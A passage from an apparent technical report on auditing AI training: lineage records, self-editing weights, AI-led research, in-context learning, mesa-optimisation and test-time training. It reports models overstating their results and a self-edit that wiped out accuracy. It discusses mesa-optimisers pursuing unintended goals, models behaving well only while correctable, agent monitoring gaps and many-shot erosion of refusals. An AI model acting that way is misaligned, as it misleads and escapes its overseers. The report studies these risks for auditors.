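Models from Alibaba appear on every main branch, and models from the same family are not independent checks on each other. If they share a tendency, such as a weakness in one kind of argument, Olmo 3 could learn it from the example reasoning, and Qwen3 32B could then give it good scores.

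The tree is also incomplete, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published much less about their training data than Ai2 has. Nobody outside those companies can extend most of the branches, so an auditor can trace only a generation or two, even for one of the best-documented language models.

### Anthropic's constitution

Some developers write principles for how a model should behave and have other models apply them. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers according to a principle and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices.

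In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the earlier version as a list of standalone principles. The new one gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including material that teaches later models about it, conversations to which it is relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers.

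People wrote the constitution and anyone can read it, but it changes a model's weights only through the data that Claude produces from it. Its reasons leave more room for interpretation than short rules would. Suppose a user claims to be a nurse and asks about dangerous drug doses. One version of Claude might rank a full answer first because the information is useful, while another might prefer a cautious answer because nobody can verify the claim. Two models, each trained on one version's rankings, could behave differently under the same constitution.

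An auditor therefore needs to know which model applied the constitution, what prompts it received, and how it ranked a sample of difficult cases. The model's identity matters even more if each new Claude helps to train the next, since a misreading of the constitution could then be passed on to later models. Anthropic could check for this by having each new judge rank the same fixed set of answers and comparing its rankings with people's.

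### A model that edits its own weights

In the stages described so far, an optimiser makes the final change to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the optimiser too. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and had it write the changes as code.

A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. At each turn, the model can run code on its weights, answer practice problems with the original or edited weights, or read its own activations. It may run itself up to 20 times, with many problems in each run, and run code up to 200 times. The software blocks gradients and optimisers. The edits affect only the copy under test, so the copy that makes them keeps its original weights throughout.

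In the main protocol, the software finally tests the edit on 256 problems that the model could not use earlier. After receiving the result, the model submits or withdraws the edit. Fan and colleagues then tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model got 57.2% of its answers right on these problems.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems, in points | Decision | Change on the 490 new problems, in points |
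|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5, not statistically significant |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in the output of layer 63 and made it four times as strong | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3 and 4 | None kept | No test | Withdrew | No test |
| 5 | Raised a decay rate in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | No test |
| 6 | Lowered a decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | No test |
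| 7 | None kept | No test | Withdrew | No test |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

The gain in session 8 is well supported. Of the 3,920 answers, 439 were right only with the edit and 182 only without it, a net gain of 257, or 6.6%. The share of answers that ran out of tokens before finishing fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The original model sometimes found the right answer and then repeated a sentence until it reached the token limit. Much of the gain therefore probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

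Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But every session restarted from the base weights and differed from the others only in its random seed. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, so session 8 didn't build on session 2. Three unrelated results would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The sessions show that the model can sometimes improve itself once, but not that it can keep building on its improvements.

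An earlier protocol had no test on held-out problems. In the first session, the 27B model withdrew its edit. In the second, it slightly weakened one direction in the output of layer 8 and scored 1.1 points higher on the 490 problems.

Smaller models from the same family failed. Most of the 2B model's code didn't run, and the model made no edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights and could then solve none of the problems in its own tests. It withdrew its edits at the end. The 9B model also added noise but submitted its edit, and its accuracy on 200 new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

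Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from only one analysed self-editing session for each smaller model, compared with ten for the 27B model under the two protocols. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in the only session where its practice answers had the same token limit as the smaller models' answers.

In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, which reduced the 27B model's accuracy to zero. They told an undamaged copy only that some values were corrupt. The copy found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped those in 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

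The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Average accuracy over six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. However, the fault was unusually easy to find because the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical size, while the ratio was no higher than about 162 in any other output matrix the model checked. Noise 30% as strong as the noise that caused the damage had barely reduced accuracy.

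### Whether self-editing removes the wall between training and inference

Fan and colleagues call the separation between training and inference "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". They are right that changing a model's weights doesn't require the equipment normally used for training. The sessions with the largest gains took a few hours on one GPU and only ran the model forwards, as a company does when serving users.

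But a session is still a learning method, because it turns practice problems and their correct answers into new weights. Evolution strategies also change weights without calculating gradients through the network, and researchers call that training. The self-editing sessions replace the optimiser with a language model that proposes and tests changes, so they fail condition 3 more directly than most.

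They don't break condition 4, because the weights stay fixed while the model answers, and a submitted edit creates a new checkpoint that an auditor can test before anyone uses it. A developer could remove this chance to test by putting each edit into service immediately, but that would be a decision about deployment. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new version after a safety evaluation.

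The study also depended on an outside standard of success. People chose the problems, and software compared the answers with a key. The self-editing results are therefore evidence for bounded self-refinement, which Chen and colleagues define in their survey as improvement against a fixed external standard. They distinguish it from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard.

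This kind of edit can be easier to document than ordinary fine-tuning. The change from session 8 is one line of code that someone can read, apply to the base weights and reverse. The effects of such an edit still need testing, as the 9B model's edit shows.

### AI systems that do the research

Models also take part in AI research by writing training code, running experiments and proposing methods. Developers and outside groups published several measurements of this in late 2026.

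Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

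Anthropic based the figure on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rise since February is so large that it is probably real, but a different rater could produce a different share.

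METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between mid-August and late October studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

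Staff estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Outsiders can't check METR's own estimate in detail because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

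In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, as saying that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in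 recent gains.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and compared their best methods with a recent human-designed method that neither model had been exposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

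| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its research and development led by Claude | 26% in August, with people supervising |
| METR | Pace of model improvement at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace, possibly 1.3 to 3 times |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished alone | 46% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of its own AI progress | No significant speed-up |
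| Epoch AI | Gain from a newly invented training method, compared with a human one | 15% and 2% |

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% of the original time, so it would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. This fits the Anthropic staff's report to METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous work.

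Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to have had different experiences. They may use AI differently, but each also relies on its own capability index, so we can't tell from the public evidence how much of the difference is real.

Condition 3 concerns what the AI contributed, not how much time it saved. If Claude writes a training script, people can read and run it without Claude, but they have to run a reward model to find out how it scores an answer. AI-written code is therefore easier to audit than an AI judge, provided someone reads it.

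People review only a small part of what agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. An agent's decision to drop a dataset or change a scoring rule could easily be in the logs without anyone on staff knowing.

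### How an undocumented ancestor would show

The simplest sign is that the model names another company's chatbot when asked who made it. This is weak evidence, since a model can pick up the name from the many chatbot conversations on the web.

Shared mistakes can reveal more. Suppose two models get the same 300 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If the models chose among those options at random, they would agree on about 100 questions. Agreement on 200 would suggest a connection, but some wrong options tend to mislead any model. The auditor should therefore compare the pair with several unrelated models of similar ability.

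A model's weights can reveal an undeclared starting model, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of them close to their original values. They are much less useful for finding a teacher or a judge, because a student can copy a teacher's answers while having a different architecture, and a judge contributes only scores.

A model's style can suggest which reward model was used to train it. If its answers have become longer and more flattering than the example answers it learned from, the auditor can have candidate reward models score both sets. A candidate that scores the new style much higher may have been the one used. But many reward models give long answers higher scores, so this test too can only raise a suspicion.

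The developer's own records are usually better evidence than any of these tests. Training code contains the names of models, and bills from other AI companies show when and how heavily the developer used their models. An auditor can compare these records with the list of declared ancestors and ask about any models that were not declared. Old public datasets need particular attention because the developer may not know that a model wrote part of one.

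### What a lineage record should hold

The record needs a separate entry for each use of each ancestor model. Qwen3 32B, for example, would have one entry for generating answers and another for judging. If the record listed only names, a reader who saw Qwen3 0.6B listed for Olmo 3 might wrongly assume that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate it.

| Item | What the developer should record |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact checkpoint, or the name and date of an online service, and whether anyone can still run it |
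| Role | Whether it supplied starting weights, chose data, wrote text, gave scores or wrote training code, and at which stage |
| Instructions | The prompts and scoring rules, including the version of any constitution |
| Output | How much it produced, how much survived filtering, and a saved sample that includes rejected material |
| Checks | Which outputs people or programs checked, and how often they found errors |
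| Its own ancestors | The same information for earlier models, or a statement that it is unknown |

If a model edits its own weights, the developer should also keep the base checkpoint, the editing code and the results of withdrawn sessions. Someone who saw only session 8 of Fan and colleagues' study would think the method far more reliable than it was. If research agents helped to make the model, the record should list the decisions they made about data, objectives and evaluation, and link to their logs.

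Developers can't trace a model's full ancestry, so they should put the most effort into ancestors whose output nobody checked independently. If a program verified every answer in a set of mathematics problems, the teacher model's wrong answers did not get through, although its style and reasoning habits may have. A model that judged open-ended conversations needs closer study, especially if it also wrote the examples.

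Developers should save this material during training. Companies withdraw old models from their online services, and an auditor can't use a withdrawn judge to score new answers. The saved prompts, scores and rejected answers may then be the only evidence of what the judge rewarded.

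## Checking whether the model learns from its prompt

Condition 4, that learning stops when training ends, clearly fails if a system keeps changing its weights while people use it. It is harder to judge whether the condition holds for a model whose weights stay fixed after training but which gets better at a task from material in its prompt.

Suppose a clothing shop has its own codes for returned goods. An employee types "torn sleeve: K2, wrong colour: K7, broken zip: K2, too small: K7, missing button:" and a language model continues with "K2". The model needs the examples because the shop invented the codes. If the employee starts a new conversation and types only "missing button", the model has no way to arrive at K2.

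Researchers call this in-context learning, a term Brown and colleagues introduced with GPT-3 in 2020. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) quotes their definition, in which the model "is conditioned on" an instruction or a few demonstrations, then completes further cases by predicting what comes next. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ability first appeared in models with around 100 billion weights, and the size needed has been shrinking since.

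The word "learning" is disputed here because only part of what the model uses comes from the prompt. In the shop example, the model got the link between K2 and damaged goods from the prompt, but its ability to tell damaged goods from goods that don't suit the customer came from pre-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls in-context learning a new type of learning, alongside supervised and reinforcement learning, yet explains it as examples activating knowledge already in the weights.

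In the notation used for the textbook picture, a model with weights w predicts f(w, x). If the prompt also contains examples C, the prediction is

f(w, (C, x))

With w frozen, this is a function of examples and a query, like F(D, x). So by Kirsch and colleagues' definition, it is a learning algorithm if more examples improve its predictions. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) similarly describes a frozen model as an operator that turns a context into a function for answering queries.

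On this view, training has produced a learning algorithm inside the model. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces the idea to the GPT-3 paper and describes it as two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training on a broad range of tasks. The inner loop runs entirely during inference and changes only the model's activations. With a learned optimiser such as VeLO, the inner loop instead changes another model's weights.

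### Learned optimisation inside a model

A stronger claim is that training can produce a model that runs its own optimisation process. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the process that trained it. They define an optimiser more broadly than the update rule of a training run, as any system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system.

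A system's results don't make it an optimiser in this sense. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it performs no search, because its designer already did the searching.

Adapting and optimising can therefore each occur without the other. A program that predicts the average of the numbers in its prompt adapts to each new number without searching for anything. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser, but it may not adapt its play from one game to the next.

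The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

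They also offer a simple model of when training would favour internal search. Suppose there are N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total of P units of effort to spend, and it costs f(x) units to build a search process that supplies x units of effort in each situation. The effort that reaches each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be 10x. With one situation, the total is 100 − 9x, so having no internal search is best. With 20 situations, the total is 5 + 0.5x, which rises until x = 10, when all the training effort goes into building the search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this model makes questionable simplifications, but it suggests that very varied training data, like that of language models, would make internal search more likely.

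Nobody can confirm that a model is a mesa-optimiser by looking at its answers, because the definition concerns internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be hard to tell whether a given network is one, partly because "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger still called optimisation notoriously difficult to define.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

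*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) works out a case small enough to check by hand. The case uses attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. For each position, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by every other position's key to get match scores, then adds up the values in proportion to those scores. Standard attention first converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The paper uses linear attention, which skips this conversion.

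Now take a linear model with weights W₀ and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One gradient step of size η on the average squared error (halved, to remove a factor of 2) changes the prediction for a new input x by

(η/N) × the sum over all examples of (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

A linear attention layer computes exactly this if the key of each example is its input xᵢ, the query is the new input x, and the value is the example's current error yᵢ − W₀xᵢ. The layer's last matrix supplies the factor η/N.

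The two calculations agree on the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) from the start of the report. Let the starting weight be 0 and the new input be 4. The match scores are 4, 8 and 12, and the values are 2, 4 and 6, so the weighted sum is 8 + 32 + 72 = 112. Multiplying this by 0.05 gives a prediction of 5.6. The first step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.025, moved the weight from 0 to 1.4, which also gives a prediction of 1.4 × 4 = 5.6. (The factor of 0.05 is twice the step size because that loss was a plain sum of squares.) The attention layer makes the same prediction without storing the weight 1.4 anywhere.

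The construction shows what a layer could do, so von Oswald and colleagues also checked what training produces. They trained linear attention layers on a stream of random regression problems, most with ten examples of ten input numbers each. A single trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Training also produced a good step size, as an outer loop does for a learned optimiser. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

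Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that trained transformers become mesa-optimisers. The single layer does not fit the 2019 definition well because it computes one weighted sum, compares no alternatives and contains no explicit representation of the squared error. A stack of layers that refines an answer step by step fits better. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results on these simplified transformers to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

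Their construction also shows how a learning process in frozen weights can depend on prompt length. The factor η/N is part of the weights, so it stays the same when N changes. If the prompt lists the same three points twice, the weighted sum doubles and the prediction rises from 5.6 to 11.2. Listing them three times raises it to 16.8. The right answer is 8, so repeating correct examples makes the prediction worse. Standard attention would not fail in quite this way, because its shares always add up to 1, but it can have other limits.

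### Rewriting a context as a change to the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues needed special weights and prompts. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a result that needs neither. It applies to a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. If the context is removed, changing one of the block's weight matrices in a particular way gives the same output as before.

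Let W be the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query without the context, and let δ be the amount that the context adds to that output. The required change is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, let W = [[1, 0], [0, 3]], which multiplies the first number in its input by 1 and the second by 3. Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it.

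1. The context adds δ = (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2).
2. Multiplying by W gives Wδ = (0, 6).
3. Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives ΔW = [[0, 0], [6, 0]]. The squared length of a is 1, so the division changes nothing.

With the context, the original matrix W turns (1, 2) into (1, 6). Without the context, the changed matrix [[1, 0], [6, 3]] turns (1, 0) into the same vector, (1, 6). The rest of the feedforward network receives the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same output.

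The change has rank 1, like the smallest possible adapter, because all its rows are multiples of a single row. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change that works, and that it doesn't affect the output for inputs at right angles to a. In the example, both the old and the new matrix turn (0, 1) into (0, 3). Most real transformers also have connections that carry a block's input around its layers. In those transformers, the block also needs an added vector. In a ten-layer transformer, the two routes agreed to about one part in a million.

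Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to the arrangement of normalisation layers that transformers commonly use. Their calculations closely matched the behaviour of a five-layer transformer on regression problems. They have not tested the extended result on language models, and they consider only one step of text generation at a time.

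### What the rank-1 result proves

The result does not prove that the model learns from its context, because the derivation uses only the fact that the context changed the attention output. Suppose the employee pastes in random characters and the attention output becomes (4, −1). The formula gives ΔW = [[3, 0], [−3, 0]], and both routes lead to (4, −3). The random text has "updated the weights" in the same sense as a helpful example would.

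Dherin and colleagues note that the formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They also say that the weight change is implicit, meaning that the computer never carries it out. The change describes a different calculation that would have given the same output.

They also show that, as the model reads one token after another, the implicit changes look like steps of gradient descent. As they note, this too is mostly algebra, because any series of changes can be written that way. If a weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −3, we can describe this as one step of gradient descent on the loss −5w and then one on 8w, each with a step size of 1. But we chose both losses to fit the changes afterwards, so we can't use them to judge whether the weight was getting closer to anything useful.

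The implicit change also differs from fine-tuning because it depends on the query. Suppose the same context changes the attention output for a second query from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The correct result for this query is (1, 3), but the matrix from the first query gives (0, 3). The second query needs its own change, [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. A developer therefore generally can't save one file that exactly reproduces the model after it has read the context.

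A single fixed change may approximate the separate changes for each query. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to the changes for up to 100 queries, using a one-layer transformer trained on regression. The more queries they used, the better the fixed change worked for new ones.

Their best evidence for learning comes from another experiment. They took a transformer trained on regression problems and compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error on new inputs in similar ways, and the two sets of changes pointed in very similar directions. An identity that holds for untrained weights can't explain this. However, the transformer had been trained only on problems of this kind, so we can't infer from this experiment what happens in a model trained on ordinary text.

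### Experiments on language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tried to close that gap. Von Oswald and colleagues had established that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues distinguished this from the claim that models do so after ordinary pre-training, which they tested mainly on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

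They first checked the weights. For von Oswald and colleagues' construction to work in a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the query and key matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer values near zero.

Shen and colleagues then tested the effect of example order. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. When they put eight labelled news articles into the prompt in ten different orders, LLaMA's predictions varied much more than after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with SGD and Adam.

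Finally, they gave LLaMA up to eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned copies of it on the same examples, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these tokens less than replacing prompting with fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning was also usually less accurate than prompting. On four tasks, the fine-tuned copies were 36% to 49% accurate with eight examples, and it took 512 examples to raise their accuracy to between 65% and 75%.

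These results are good evidence against the idea that LLaMA-7B fine-tunes itself by gradient descent as it reads. They don't rule out every version of the idea, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the places where a smaller model might be hidden. They also don't show that LLaMA wasn't learning, because two optimisers can also produce models that disagree, and some textbook learning algorithms depend on the order of the examples.

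To separate learning from recall, researchers need a task that can't have appeared in the model's pre-training data. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented artificial languages whose strings follow a hidden grammar. One rule, for example, allows a certain part of a string to be either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt, with no instructions.

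They then tested whether each model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models.

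Scores generally rose with the number of examples in the prompt. No model had seen these languages before, so the models must have learned something about the grammar from the prompt. This is the clearest evidence here that in-context learning can go beyond recalling a known task, although a score of 0.78 is far from mastery.

Three further findings from Ghosh and colleagues show how it differs from fine-tuning:

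- The strings that were hard for a prompted model also tended to be hard for a fine-tuned one, but this similarity usually weakened as the number of examples grew.
- Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected prompted models much more than fine-tuned ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, in-context learning worked worst with tokens that had hardly appeared in pre-training.
- Neither method was clearly better on languages with altered grammars. Both did well only on the language closest to the one in the examples.

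The ranking of models was also hard to predict. Llama-2-7B learned well from the prompt, while the newer Llama-3.1-8B learned poorly. Ghosh and colleagues tested only models without instruction training and limited the main comparison to 32 examples, because some of the models can't take longer prompts. These results therefore don't apply to today's largest models, which may do much better.

### Learning, or a fixed function of the input

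In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues write that some researchers attribute in-context learning to the memorisation of vast amounts of data, while others attribute it to a real algorithm that develops in the model.

The case against calling it learning is that the examples only determine which of its existing skills the model uses. Suppose pre-training has left a model with two rules, doubling and squaring, and a prior probability of 90% for doubling. The example "2 gives 4" fits both rules, so the probabilities stay the same. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews several explanations, one of which is that the model averages over the rules that fit. If so, it predicts 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 for an input of 5. After "3 gives 9", only squaring fits, and the prediction becomes 25. The model has improved, but it could never have arrived at a rule it did not already have.

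In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that if the pre-training data are a mixture of tasks, a frozen model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples in the prompt. They describe this as identifying the task more than learning it. In their review of earlier work, Dherin and colleagues describe an experiment by Min and colleagues, who replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy did not fall dramatically, as it should have if the model had been learning from the labels.

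The opposing case also rests on experiments with labels. Dherin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who swapped the labels and found that larger models began to follow the swapped ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn truly new tasks this way. But the models struggled to overcome preferences from pre-training and did not weigh all the information in the prompt equally. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) accepts that pre-training strongly affects how a model interprets examples, but also reports signs of "real learning".

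The model is a fixed function and a prompt is an input like any other, but this doesn't settle whether the model learns from its prompt, because a fixed function can also be a learning algorithm. For example, a program for least-squares regression takes a set of data points and a query as input and learns a slope from the data, even though its code never changes.

De Wynter (2025) takes a similar view in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, arguing that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, although the model doesn't explicitly encode what it observes, and that only experiments can show how well it learns. The forum post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* shows how hard it is to keep the two levels apart. It sharply distinguished the algorithm that produced ChatGPT from the algorithm that is ChatGPT, but its author withdrew most of the post after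 reading the comments and thinking more about in-context learning.

The evidence favours calling it learning, though it relies heavily on what pre-training stored in the weights. The extent of that reliance varies with the model and the task, so neither side's description will be right for every system.

The stored file meets condition 4, because an auditor can load the same weights in January and June, supply the same prompt and get the same probabilities for the next token. The behaviour that users see fails the condition, because a user who has supplied 50 examples is using a different predictor from a user who has supplied none. This learning lasts only as long as the context, unless the product saves the text and supplies it again later.

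### Testing a model over a range of contexts

An auditor can find out how much a model's behaviour depends on the context by repeating the important tests with changes to the length and content of the text before the question. This doesn't require settling whether the model contains a mesa-optimiser.

| What to vary | How | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | None, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest prompt the product allows | Whether results improve, level off or get worse |
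| Labels | Correct, random and swapped | If random labels do little harm, the examples mainly identify the task. If the model follows swapped labels, it takes the rule from the prompt |
| Order | The same examples in about ten orders | A wide spread means that one order is not a reliable test |
| Symbols | The same task with unfamiliar names or codes | A large drop means that the result depends on familiar wording |
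| Unrelated text | Filler as long as the examples | Separates the effect of length from the effect of content |

The same tests work for unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request in an empty conversation, the auditor should repeat the request after examples of other harmful requests being answered, adding more examples each time. The auditor can then report the number of examples at which the model starts to refuse less often, or the largest number at which it still refused as often as before.

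Long contexts need separate tests. Hubinger and colleagues note that deployment can differ from training, for example because the system runs for longer or has more memories. A model that behaves well only while it can be corrected, which was their concern, could use such a difference as a cue. A more ordinary reason for these tests is that the attention layer with a fixed step size went wrong when it was given more examples, even though the examples were correct.

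Every evaluation report should therefore include the range of contexts tested. For instance, the results might apply to prompts of up to 8,000 tokens with at most 32 examples, all correctly labelled and in English. If the developer sees in its logs that customers often use prompts of 100,000 tokens, the auditor has not tested the model as those customers use it. The developer can then pay for longer tests or limit prompts to the tested length until someone has run those tests.

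## Checking whether the weights change while the model is in use

A model that picks up a shop's return codes from its prompt loses them when the conversation ends, and its stored weights never change. In test-time training, the system changes some of the model's weights while the model reads or answers. Other systems save notes about a user and add them to later prompts without changing the weights. Either practice can violate condition 4, that learning stops when training ends, so an auditor needs to know what changes, how long the change lasts and how to undo it.

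### How TTT-E2E learns from a document

An ordinary transformer looks back at every earlier token for each new one, which gets slower as the text gets longer. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to a window of about 8,000 recent tokens and use the weights to store what came before. Their method, TTT-E2E, works as follows:

1. The model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it.
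2. The system takes one gradient step to reduce the average loss on those predictions.
3. The model reads the next batch with the new weights, and so on to the end of the prompt.
4. The model writes its answer. Each time it has written another full batch, the system takes a gradient step on that text too.

If W₀ stands for the starting weights and η for the step size, the update after batch i is

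W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (average gradient over batch i, calculated at W_{i−1})

A prompt of 128,000 tokens has 128 batches, so the weights change 128 times before the answer begins.

Tandon and colleagues keep most of the model frozen and update only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the blocks, because updating the attention, normalisation or word-embedding layers made training unstable. Each of those blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pre-training. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough for the model to use long texts as well as one with full attention does. Updating six layers was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well as six.

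An outer loop prepares the starting weights, W₀. It runs the updates on each training text as if a user had supplied it, then adjusts W₀ to lower the average loss during those updates. This applies the idea behind MAML to single texts instead of whole datasets. In a small test on a model without attention, updating ordinarily trained weights helped only slightly. With prepared starting weights, the same updates brought the model's performance close to that of a model with full attention.

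The main results come from models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. With a context of 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention and processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, fell further behind full attention as the context grew. The main drawback of TTT-E2E was that training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at a context of 8,000 tokens.

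The loss was already lower on the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so some of the advantage doesn't come from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the text immediately ahead, since later updates will prepare the model for the rest. An auditor who used only short prompts would therefore test weights that the system replaces early in any long document.

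The updates also seem to store the gist of a text rather than its details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6% of the time. TTT-E2E's attention window covers about 6% of that text, and a model with the same window but no updates scored 7%, so the changed weights probably stored nothing about the passkey. Other update rules may do better. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on a passkey test at eight times the training length.

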